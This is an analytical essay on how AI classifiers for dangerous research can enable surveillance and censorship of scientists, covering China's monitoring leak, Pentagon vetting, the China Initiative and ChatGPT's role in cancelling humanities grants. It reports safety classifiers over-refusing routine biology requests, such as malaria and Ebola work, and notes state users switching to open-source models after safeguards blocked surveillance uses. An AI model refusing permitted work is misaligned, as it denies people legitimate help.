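Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, gave an early warning about the second premise in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They wrote that a language model can learn to recognize a specific type of text from only a few examples. Monitoring a population's writing had previously taken enormous numbers of human analysts, so they expected this ability to cut the cost of finding and censoring dissenters. They also noted that social networks already used language models to detect hate speech, and that malicious actors might misuse such classifiers. They marked the risk as "anticipated", meaning that its likelihood had yet to be established.

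People have since done what Weidinger and colleagues anticipated. In March 2025 the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, described a large dataset that a blogger had found on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. It contained instructions for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and sort articles into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". The highest-priority categories are military information, social developments and current affairs. Anyone can paste the instructions and an article into an ordinary Chinese chatbot, which returns the category in a format other software can read. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes what appears to be the same leak and puts it at 133,000 items. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had produced the data or that regulators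 had ordered the classification.

These instructions have much the same form as those of Sharma and colleagues: a role, a task, a list of categories and rules for the output. A person who can write one set can therefore write the other, though the resemblance does not mean that either team borrowed from the other.

By 2026 there was also evidence that language models were being used for surveillance and censorship. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users in China who had the company's model, Claude, score social media posts and news articles for political sensitivity and flag possible targets for "control". One intelligence unit for religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. None of the surveillance cases Anthropic found involved its most powerful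 models. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, likewise describes Chinese authorities using language models to automate censorship.

Writing a new criterion is much easier than writing one that works well. For example, the China Media Project found that articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two different categories. But false flags deter a censor less than a biosecurity team. The team has to spend an expert's time on each one, whereas a censor who wants a list of suspects can leave the suspects to deal with the errors. The low precision discussed in the previous section is therefore a bigger problem for the intended use of a danger classifier than for many of the uses people fear.

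### Who could use the results against scientists

Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only titles and abstracts to score. The bioRxiv records they downloaded also list the authors, the corresponding author and that author's institution, and the instructions require the model to return each paper's identifier unchanged. Any such study needs an identifier to match scores to papers, but someone else could use it to sort the scores by person or university. The records do not list funders, but they give the identifier of the published version, and published papers usually name their funders. This is enough to support the third premise.

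The fourth premise is about people, so inspecting the software cannot establish it. Funders, employers and governments have legitimate reasons to want to know about dangerous research. They may also want to cut a budget, avoid embarrassment or please a minister, and in 2025 US officials used a chatbot to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. In a passage quoted in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015), the media scholar Mark Andrejevic calls function creep "all but irresistible" because the same statistical techniques serve marketing, credit scoring and counterterrorism. The passage gives a reason for the temptation but no estimate of how often people yield to it. The surveillance cases are also weak evidence about scientists, because Anthropic found that the targets in nearly all of them were diaspora and dissident communities that the same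 governments had long pursued.

Builders have done little to reduce the temptation to put their software to other uses. In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language software, and 77 percent of the 48 who finished considered dual use at least somewhat important to their own research. Yet when asked how they prevented misuse, the most common answer, at 32 percent, was that they took no steps. The sample was small and self-selected, so the true share who take no steps could well be higher.

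### Whether censors need a danger classifier

The conclusion may not follow even if all four premises are true, because censors already have keyword search and general chatbots. A ministry that wants to screen papers for disloyalty can write its own hundred words of definitions. None of the monitoring systems described above began as a safety tool.

State surveillance does not depend on any one AI supplier. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that some users moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards got in their way. Mali's government ran its surveillance platform on other models. Klein also told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. On this evidence, one more classifier adds almost nothing to what a determined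 censor can do, though open code may make a difference to less capable users.

But along with the software, the ministry needs access to manuscripts, staff who will act on the flags, and a justification that editors and scientists will accept. A routine safety screen could supply all of these. Sharma and colleagues hope that major preprint servers, funders and journals will adopt similar "screening metadata", meaning a standard record of each paper's results. They expect that researchers would then "adapt regardless of national policy", and they present it as an advantage that their proposals need no new legislation or central authority. This is also a weakness, because if no law set up the screen, nobody would have to change a law to screen for something else. Editing the instructions would be enough, and few people outside the institutions that run the screen would have any reason to notice.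 These conditions favor function creep in Koops's sense.

China's monitoring industry shows that a routine can survive changes in its software. The industry grew after 2007, when online outrage over slave labor at brick kilns in Shanxi province alarmed officials. State media, companies and universities set up centers whose analysts tracked public opinion for paying clients, and by 2013 local governments made up 57 percent of those clients. A journal under the central government urged the industry to adopt big data in 2016, and language models now appear to be taking over work that analysts did by hand. But the industry served political control from the beginning, so we can't infer from its history how often a safety routine turns political.

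The reply is therefore strongest for countries where officials cannot order journals and preprint servers to cooperate. A government that needs the cooperation of independent editors gains much more from a safety screen than one that already controls its scientific institutions and so has the access and the staff. This narrows the original conclusion to the claim that publishing a method for classifying dangerous research adds little risk of censorship. Making such screening a normal condition of funding or publication could add a good deal, including in places where scientists are now relatively free.

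### The cost of going without

Refusing to use danger classifiers also carries a risk, because hazardous work can go unnoticed. Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries have formal systems for overseeing dual-use research of concern (DURC). They also warn that researchers can avoid a journal's stricter review by posting on a preprint server. Once others have copied a dangerous method from a server, nobody can reliably withdraw it. A small risk of political misuse might be worth accepting to prevent even one such case.

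The weight this deserves depends on how many dangerous papers the classifier would find that human screeners would miss, which nobody has measured. A preprint server could also compromise by running a classifier on its own submissions, showing the flags only to its biosecurity reviewers and deleting the scores once they had decided. This would keep most of the safety benefit, which comes from experts reading the few manuscripts that need them. It would give up the common record that Sharma and colleagues want, and some ability to study how hazardous information spreads. An employer or ministry that later asked for the flags would find very little, but deletion would not protect scientists from a government that could order the server to keep the scores.

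## Surveillance of scientists and the limits of screening only published work

Deleting scores limits what an employer or ministry can obtain after a classifier has run. The first safeguard that Sharma and colleagues offer, a published-only rule, takes effect earlier. Under this rule, the classifier reads only work that is already public and does not track individual scientists. Outsiders can check that the work was public by comparing the list of screened texts with the public record. It is much harder to check that scientists are not tracked, because that part of the rule is a promise about what people will do with the results.

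### When sorting papers becomes watching people

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence, manage or sanction them. Surveillance in this sense needs a justification, but it is not always wrong. A university practises it when it reads every candidate's publications before deciding on promotions, and few scientists object. Software that only sorts papers does not yet meet this definition.

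A very small change can turn screening papers into surveillance of scientists. Suppose a preprint server keeps a file of flagged manuscripts. If its staff count the flags by month and topic, they are studying the literature. If they send each flagged manuscript to an expert, they are still assessing the manuscript, although the expert may know who wrote it. But if they sort the file by author and treat a virologist's next manuscript more strictly because she has four earlier flags, they have started keeping a record on her, even if every paper in the file is public and the purpose is still safety.

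Removing names from the file would not help much, because each paper's identifier still leads to its authors. Even a count of flags by institution identifies a person if the institution has only one laboratory that works on viruses.

### The case for reading only public work

By choosing to publish, authors invite strangers to read, test and criticize their work. If authors could decide who analyzes a published paper, fraudulent authors would benefit most. Researchers can look for paper-mill articles in bulk only because anyone may run software over the literature. Screening only published work leaves drafts, emails, laboratory notebooks and peer reviews unexamined. Scientists use these to try out ideas they may later drop, and they would probably try fewer if they thought someone was scoring them.

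The meaning of "published" is less clear. Preprint servers screen manuscripts before posting them, so a classifier used at that stage processes unpublished work, even if the manuscript becomes public two days later. Funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) post summaries of the grants they award, which makes a project public before it has any results. Applicants accept this as a condition of funding, which is less voluntary than submitting a finished paper to a journal. Builders who promise to screen only published work should say whether they include grant summaries and whether they wait until a preprint is online before screening it.

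### Aggregation

Combining public texts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The US legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this aggregation in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). People give out pieces of information that each disclose little, and do not expect anyone to combine them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1989, when journalists asked the FBI for its summary of a man's criminal record. The court held that releasing the summary could invade his privacy even if the separate records were public, because anyone without the summary would have had to search courthouses and police stations across the country to find them.

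A scientific paper typically gives its authors' names, employers, funders and collaborators. Ten years of papers show whom a scientist has worked with, when she changed subject and which foreign institutions she has had ties to. Sharma and colleagues kept author names out of the scoring, which stops the model from scoring a paper by who wrote it, but the names are still in their dataset, so anyone who has it could sort the scores by author. Companies also sell tools for connecting such records. Digital Science, which advertises the world's largest connected research database, lists research security among the uses of its products. In October 2026 it reported that researchers' short-term ties may fall outside US disclosure rules.

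Aggregation also multiplies errors. Suppose a classifier has 99 percent specificity, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless paper in a hundred. If its errors are independent, the chance that a scientist with *n* harmless papers gets at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If errors were independent, software with 99 percent specificity would have about a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of a scientist's 10 harmless papers, and an 18 percent chance for 20 papers. With 90 percent specificity, the chances would be 65 and 88 percent. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a laboratory that studies one listed virus will use the same words in many papers. An official who sees five flags beside a scientist's name may therefore mistake one repeated error for five separate pieces of evidence.

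Scientists list their own papers in CVs, and search engines build a profile for anyone who has published, so it is hard to object to someone merely collecting a scientist's papers in one place. Adding danger scores to the collection, or showing the result to officials, needs a separate justification. To explain why those steps matter, we need a theory of which uses of public information are appropriate.

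### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that privacy depends on whether information moves in the way people in a given setting expect, not on whether it is secret or public. A family doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist, but should not share it with the patient's employer. She says a flow that respects such expectations has contextual integrity, and she describes flows by five elements. The second use in the table is the one imagined earlier, in which a ministry uses flags to decide which scientists may travel.

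| Element | A scientist reads a published paper | A ministry decides who may travel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mainly the virus, and incidentally the authors | The author |
| Sender | The author, through a journal | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Recipient | Other scientists and the public | Officials |
| Type of information | Findings and methods | A danger score attached to a name |
| Terms of the flow | Readers may use and criticize the work, with credit | Officials may restrict the author, who may never see the score |

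All five elements change, even though the ministry's classifier processes only public papers. Nissenbaum treats a departure from settled expectations as a warning, which should prompt someone to ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A journal's request for a biosecurity expert to read a flagged manuscript would probably pass this test, since preventing harm is among the aims of responsible publishing, but the travel ban probably would not.

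Contextual integrity is less decisive when people disagree about a context's purposes. A defense ministry could argue that a military funder exists partly to protect research from foreign theft, and that applicants know this. A critic could reply that open research depends on foreign co-authors. The theory explains why "it was already public" is not a sufficient defense, but it can't show which side is right.

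### The Pentagon's plan to screen academics

Governments already use published work to vet the people who wrote it. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, funds much university research that scientists are free to publish. Its inspector general completed an *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) in May of that year. The military technology news site C4ISRNET (2026), whose sister publication Defense News obtained the evaluation, reported that the department had two overseers to check more than 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. About 80 percent of the Air Force transactions that the evaluators sampled lacked papers that could reveal a problematic relationship.

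The department responded in January 2026 with new measures, announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. They include a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks, and "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities where practicable". The software is meant to find foreign influence, not dangerous biology. Its use is still surveillance, whether or not it is justified, because it involves collecting information about scientists, partly from public sources, to decide whether and on what terms to fund them.

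#### What the reviewers look at

The department has not disclosed what the software reads. It told C4ISRNET that it does not give specifics about the criteria and weights in its threat assessments, whether done by people or machines. Its general rules for reviews are public, however. In a decision table, the Department of War (2026) tells its funding offices to look for signs of foreign funding or affiliation in proposals, publications, CVs, university web pages and social media posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Research Security* (2026) that the department also checks proposals against commercially available information.

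If a scientist has written a journal article in the past five years with someone who belongs to an organization on any of 13 government lists, the funding office must require measures to reduce the risk, but it cannot reject the proposal for that reason alone. The test applies "at the time of review", so an old paper can become a problem because a co-author has since changed jobs or the government has since added an institution to a list, neither of which the authors could have known about when they chose to publish.

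The rules have become stricter by using more lists and milder by looking back fewer years. The previous version used four lists and looked back ten years, according to *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm calls the attention to co-authors a real challenge for universities, because some people named on a paper contribute very little to it. If, hypothetically, each co-author had a 1 percent chance of belonging to a listed organization, a scientist with 100 co-authors would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one who did.

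#### Supporters and critics

Supporters point out that two people cannot read 27,000 files. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose investigations preceded the new measures, found about 1,400 publications over two years from Pentagon-funded research that involved Chinese government partners, including more than 700 with partners tied to China's defense industry. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the Pentagon's National Defense University, presents continuous vetting as a way to keep such investments secure. David Cattler, who until 2025 led the agency that vets people for security clearances, told C4ISRNET that automation helps people pick out what matters from many duplicate alerts, but that human analysts must still judge context and intent.

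Critics worry that the software will repeat old mistakes faster. The committee had used AI tools in its own research, and university representatives found errors in its report. The report named a state laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no US authors or federal funding. The report also counted a paper on transistors as Pentagon-funded because it referred to other work funded by the US military. Both mistakes came from misreading published text, and a larger collection of papers would not have prevented them. Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum said that the Pentagon had neither explained what data the tools would collect nor asked the community for its views, which added to fears of ethnic profiling.

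The evidence on discrimination is mixed. GAO found that none of the five largest research funders, including the Pentagon, had assessed whether its safeguards prevent discrimination, and only NIH collects data that could help with such an assessment. China was the country of concern in 570 of NIH's 657 allegations, and most of the researchers involved identified as Asian. But the share of cases that ended in a serious violation did not differ significantly by race, so GAO saw no sign of discrimination in the outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring, although it does not account for the harm to people whom NIH investigated and cleared.

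The Pentagon went further in August 2026, when it told 30 universities to audit their own links to listed foreign organizations. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, reports that the audits led to more than 80 actions to end relationships. Some of these were precautionary and concerned organizations not specifically on the list. Harper does not indicate that software prompted these decisions. Other agencies are also adopting AI screening. The Transportation Department now uses it to look for links to adversaries among applicants for its research grants, according to Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*.

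### The China Initiative

Critics fear mistakes that human investigators already made in the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and research theft. About 30 percent of its 77 cases concerned academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding, according to C4ISRNET. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist. WilmerHale's *DOJ’s “China Initiative” Falters* (2021) notes that officials described the academics in the language of spying, but mostly charged them with non-disclosure, false statements, and tax or visa fraud. The department maintained that these cases were critical to protecting sensitive technology.

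Many of the cases failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) describes seven that collapsed within about three months, including that of Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee whom a judge acquitted. The newspaper counted 12 prosecutions involving academic institutions, four of which led to convictions (cited in The China Project's *Calls to end ‘China Initiative’ intensify after Anming Hu acquittal*, 2021). None of the 12 produced evidence of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. In January 2022 prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain their case against Gang Chen, a nanoengineer at MIT, and a judge dismissed all charges (Thomas, 2022). The department ended the program under that name the next month.

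The best-known conviction is that of Charles Lieber, a chemist at Harvard. A jury found in December 2021 that he had lied to investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment program. His work for a university in Wuhan included publishing articles and applying for patents, according to the law firm Orrick (2021). In 2022, a jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, on four counts, and the university fired him. The judge then acquitted him of fraud, according to *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022). An appeals court threw out the rest of the conviction in July 2024, which Tao told the South China Morning Post was 1,786 days after his arrest.

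The program did lead to some convictions for real theft. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) mentions clear cases of economic espionage alongside others that look like minor administrative infractions. The total is hard to establish because the Justice Department changed its record. APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, found in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* that officials had removed at least 20 cases, including acquittals and dismissals, from the department's website on one day in November 2021.

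Papers mattered in these cases as evidence of the scientists' relationships, and prosecutors did not bring charges over the papers' contents. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that investigators relied on co-authorship, affiliation and nationality as proxies for risk. They mistook co-authorship for direct contact or shared data, and old ties for current ones. He expects software trained on citation and affiliation records to inherit these assumptions. The published-only rule doesn't protect against this, because author lists and affiliations are already public.

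### The hypersonics researchers of Novosibirsk

Russia has gone further and prosecuted scientists over what they told foreign colleagues about their research. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested Anatoly Maslov, Valery Zvegintsev and Alexander Shiplyuk on charges of treason. All three were specialists in hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound) at the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, where Shiplyuk was the director.

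Their colleagues protested in an open letter in May 2023, writing that the institute's own expert commission had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks for restricted information and found none. They said the three had published in international journals and spoken at conferences, as scientists everywhere do, and concluded that any article or talk could now lead to a charge of treason. A court in St. Petersburg sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison in May 2024, and a court in Moscow sentenced Shiplyuk to 15 years that September.

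The trials were closed to the public, so outsiders cannot compare the evidence with the published papers, and the colleagues may not have known everything the prosecutors alleged. Reuters reported in 2023 that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of handing over classified material at a conference in China in 2017. He said the information was freely available online.

There is no sign that a classifier played any part in these prosecutions, and a state that can hold secret trials does not need one to prosecute scientists. But if the colleagues are right, neither publication nor official clearance protected the authors. Officials can apply a stricter idea of what is secret to papers that met the standard when they appeared. Even if scientists stop writing such papers, they can't take back those already published. Software would make it easy to search decades of papers under each new criterion,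 and it would only have to read public texts.

### Why the rule is hard to keep

These cases show that a classifier restricted to public work can still contribute to surveillance. The restriction also prevents the software from doing much of what its builders want, because other people have already read a published paper by the time the classifier screens it. A funder that wants to prevent a dangerous experiment has to look at the proposal, and a journal that wants to keep a dangerous method out of print has to look at the manuscript.

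Sharma and colleagues recognize this and call for monitoring dual-use research throughout its life cycle. They describe the stage at which they work as "the only point where scalable, pre-publication safeguards are feasible". They suggest that applicants for grants in high-risk fields complete a brief self-assessment, so that researchers become accountable before they publish. Both this and their proposal for biosafety committees to screen submissions concern the unpublished plans of named scientists, which the promise to screen only published work does not protect.

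Examining research before publication can be reasonable, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity urged it after the H5N1 dispute. The rule of screening only published work is easiest to keep when the aim is to measure, for example, how much hazardous detail the literature contains or whether the amount is rising. When the aim is prevention, institutions will keep finding reasons to look earlier. They then need other protections, such as limits on who sees a result, how long anyone keeps it and what it can be used for. Data-protection law may supply some of these.

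### AI companies and unpublished questions

AI companies already screen more than published work. When a biologist asks a chatbot to troubleshoot an experiment, the company's classifiers immediately scan her question, which may describe an idea she has not yet shown to her colleagues.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, describes a two-stage screen. A fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see that answer. OpenAI can ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Anthropic introduced classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025). The classifiers check both the user's messages and the model's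 answers in real time.

The companies also keep some of what they screen. Under Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy for consumer accounts, the company could keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as breaking the rules, and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. A score could therefore remain for five years after the conversation was deleted, when nobody could reread the text to check whether the flag was a mistake. OpenAI's standard retention period for logs from its programming interface was 30 days.

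This meets the definition of surveillance more clearly than anything in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. The material is private, and the company connects it to an account and may sanction the user. The safety argument for it is also stronger, because the company can withhold a dangerous answer before anyone receives it, while a preprint server that screens papers after posting them can act only once they are public.

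#### How often the classifiers block legitimate biology

Anthropic reports very low rates of wrongful blocking, but these are averages across all its users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent for a newer version. Most chatbot users are not asking about pathogens, so the rate among biologists may be much higher. If 1 percent of requests concerned sensitive biology and all the refusals were among those requests, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that the classifiers refused 5 percent of them.

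In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested six freely available safety classifiers on 40 routine biology research tasks and 33 that hid a biosecurity risk. Llama Guard 4 caught 76 percent of the risky tasks but also refused 55 percent of the routine ones. Nemotron accepted 88 percent of the routine tasks but caught only 9 percent of the risky ones. Five of the six classifiers refused a request about altering mosquitoes to control malaria, and four refused one about an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers reacted more to the names of diseases than to the work, much as a keyword list would.

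The test was small, most of these classifiers were not built to judge biology, and none of them protects the leading commercial models. LatchBio reports that in an earlier test of those models, the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden risk. LatchBio has a commercial interest in fewer refusals, and it is unsurprising that questions designed to look harmless got through more often. Still, the result suggests that biologists meet these blocks far more often than the overall averages imply.

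#### Vetted access

Companies deal with wrongful blocks partly by exempting people they trust. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a special access program that gives approved life-science customers a less restricted version of the model. OpenAI considers each customer's intended use and biological risk controls, and it still blocks the most dangerous answers even for them. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards also allow exemptions for vetted customers with legitimate dual-use work.

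This lets a vaccine laboratory continue its research, but the laboratory has to tell a company who it is and what it plans to study. Scientists who want fewer blocks must accept closer identification, which is the reverse of the published-only rule. A large institution with a biosafety office will also qualify more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country, even if both study the same virus for the same reason.

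### Letting researchers screen themselves

The *Dual-Use Quickscan* shows that research can be checked for risks early without collecting information about scientists. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office, part of the national public health institute, built it as a web page with 15 questions that researchers answer about their own work with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The questions cover the organism, the knowledge the work produces and the consequences of misuse. They include whether the work is likely to make the organism spread more easily and whether it could affect the tests that detect the organism. Each question has an explanation and examples from the literature.

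Researchers can run the scan anonymously before a project starts, when the work changes or produces an unexpected result, and again before publication. The answers stay on the researcher's own computer, and the Biosecurity Office neither receives nor stores them. The more questions a researcher answers with "yes", the more likely the work is to have dual-use potential, but there is no fixed cutoff. If any answer is "yes" or "unknown", the researcher should discuss the result with the institution's biorisk adviser, who can carry out a fuller assessment.

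The method has advantages in both accuracy and privacy. Researchers know what they plan to do and what they expect to happen, which an abstract often leaves out. A false alarm leads only to a conversation with a colleague, and there is no central file for a ministry to demand. The questions may also alert people to risks they had not considered. Although the scan is meant for people who work with microorganisms, a question about whether others could use their technology maliciously might have alerted the researchers who built the drug-toxicity models.

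The drawback of the Dutch tool is that nobody independently checks the answers. A dishonest researcher can answer "no" to all 15 questions, and an honest one may not recognize the danger in familiar work. Nobody can use the answers to measure how much hazardous research exists, compare institutions or find projects whose researchers never used the tool. Institutions could require proof that researchers have completed the questions without asking to see their answers. This would catch people who forgot, but not those who click through without thinking. If institutions also asked for the answers, they would learn more, but researchers would have a reason to answer less candidly.

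## Censorship by classification

The Dutch scan leaves the researcher in charge of the result, but a funder, publisher or ministry that holds flags on other people's work could use them to stop that work. Sharma and colleagues promise that their tools classify content and do not censor it. This is true of the software, since a flag by itself stops nobody. Whether a flag leads to censorship depends on what its recipients can do and want to do.

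### What counts as censorship

Censorship is the use of power to stop people from doing, publishing or reading research because of its content. It takes several forms, and a classifier could supply the list of targets for any of them.

| Form | What happens | What the author can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban before publication | Officials forbid journals to print a paper | Publish abroad, if the law allows it |
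| Removal afterwards | A publisher or server takes the paper down | Rely on copies that readers have already made |
| Withdrawal of money | A funder cancels a project because of its subject or viewpoint | Continue with other money, if there is any |
| Restricted access | Only readers in some countries, or with approved accounts, can see the work | Reach those readers |

An editor who declines a paper because its statistics are weak is also judging content, but few people would call this censorship, because the author can still publish the paper in another journal that accepts it. Rejection becomes more like censorship when editors act together. The two Oxford researchers mentioned earlier suggested that every preprint server refuse a manuscript once one of them has flagged it. The author could then not post the paper on any server until it had passed peer review, even though nobody had banned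 it.

Safety restrictions are harder to separate from censorship. When the US government's biosecurity advisers asked two journals to leave details out of the H5N1 papers, they wanted to keep people from reading certain results because of their content. Taken literally, the definition covers this. It is therefore more useful to ask when such a restriction is justified, and a reasonable test has four conditions:

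1. Someone states the harm that the text would help a reader to cause.
2. The restriction covers only the part of the text that creates this risk.
3. The author receives the reasons.
4. The author can appeal to people who did not make the decision.

The first condition does the most to keep politics out, because it requires a stated harm, such as "this section explains how to make a virus resist a vaccine." Calling a topic sensitive does not meet it, and a flag by itself meets none of the conditions.

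Some scientists reject even narrow restrictions. The virologist Peter Palese, who had worked on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, argued in *Don't censor life-saving science* (2012) that giving the H5N1 details only to vetted scientists was neither practical nor sufficient. He thought open publication of the 1918 work had helped other scientists find defenses. Evans would question the first condition, since he holds that the danger of research depends more on its social setting than on its text.

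The third condition also creates a risk, because a malicious reader could learn where to look from a public explanation of exactly which step makes a paper hazardous. An institution can reduce this risk by giving the full reasons only to the author, who already knows what the paper contains, and to whoever hears the appeal.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In 2025 US officials used a language model to help decide which humanities research should lose its funding. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that has funded the work of historians, writers, museums and archives since 1965. Outside experts review the applications, a council of private citizens makes recommendations, and the agency's chair decides. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuits, describes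 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* how officials chose which grants to cancel.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by rating every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

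Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, published a list of court exhibits that gives the number of descriptions as 1,162 (ACLS, 2026). According to the list, whenever the staff had seen some risk that a grant promoted DEI or gender ideology, Fox marked the grant as simply involving DEI. This erased the staff's distinction between low and high ratings.

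#### What ChatGPT flagged

The reasons that ChatGPT gave for answering yes show how loosely it applied the criterion:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| A museum exhibit on whaling | It would be inclusive |
| An edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
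| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | It shares cultural heritage |
| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labor in the Holocaust | It covers gender-based violence and overlooked histories |
| A documentary on the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War | It covers an event that affected Black civil rights |

The first four are mistakes on any ordinary understanding of DEI, but Fox testified that he agreed with the last two. He said the Colfax film counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". A more accurate classifier would therefore have saved the Roman laws and the concert tapes, but it would still have flagged the films about the Holocaust and the massacre, because they were what Fox was looking for.

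The labels were also inconsistent. ChatGPT flagged two of the 11 grants for new heating and cooling equipment that Fortune (2026) found in the spreadsheet. One was for a museum in Vermont, and the stated reason was environmental sustainability. ChatGPT also flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but not a program in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature.

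McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had produced whatever reasons Fox seemed to want. Nobody tested this, and the Texas program shows that ChatGPT's answer was not always yes. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any project in history or culture relates "at all" to inclusion if one looks for a connection. The instructions used by Sharma and colleagues have a similar weakness wherever a paper's topic alone can meet a criterion.

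#### From label to cancellation

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the spreadsheets he used to select grants. The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that a chatbot had written the reasons. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare any project whose stated reason made clear it had nothing to do with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. Officials also cancelled hundreds that they had never marked as DEI, because the previous administration had awarded them and officials wanted what McDonald called "a clean slate".

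Accounts of the case often cite a figure of 97 percent but disagree about what it measures. It is probably the share of grants that officials cancelled, since McMahon reports that about 1,477 grants went on the lists to cancel and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. Officials marked 1,057 grants as DEI and then cancelled them, about 72 percent of the 1,477. Neither percentage measures how often ChatGPT labelled a grant as DEI, because some of the labels came from the staff ratings. Roughly 400 grants were cancelled even though they had no DEI label.

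The recipients learned none of this from the notices, which DOGE sent from an address outside the agency's system with McDonald's typed signature. The version McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It says that the grant no longer serves the agency's needs and priorities, that the usual notification process is not possible, and that recipients should write only with urgent questions.

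The cancellations fail all four conditions for a safety restriction. Nobody claimed that a history of whaling would help a reader cause harm, the cuts covered nearly every open grant, the notices hid the actual reasons, and recipients had to sue to challenge the cuts. Losing a grant came close to stopping some recipients from doing their research. Katalin Balog, a philosopher writing a book on consciousness, had taken leave from her teaching job because her grant required it, according to the lawsuit, and then lost the rest of the grant partway through the year.

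#### The ruling of May 7, 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. She found that the cancellations violated freedom of speech, because officials had penalized grants for viewpoints they disliked and for their association with the Biden administration. She also found that the cancellations violated equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics as criteria, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds, but she did not order it to pay the money immediately. She sits on a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow her decision.

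The government had argued that Fox used ChatGPT's answers only to draw out context. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant. By the same reasoning, a US agency that cancelled a virology grant because of a classifier's flag could not blame the software.

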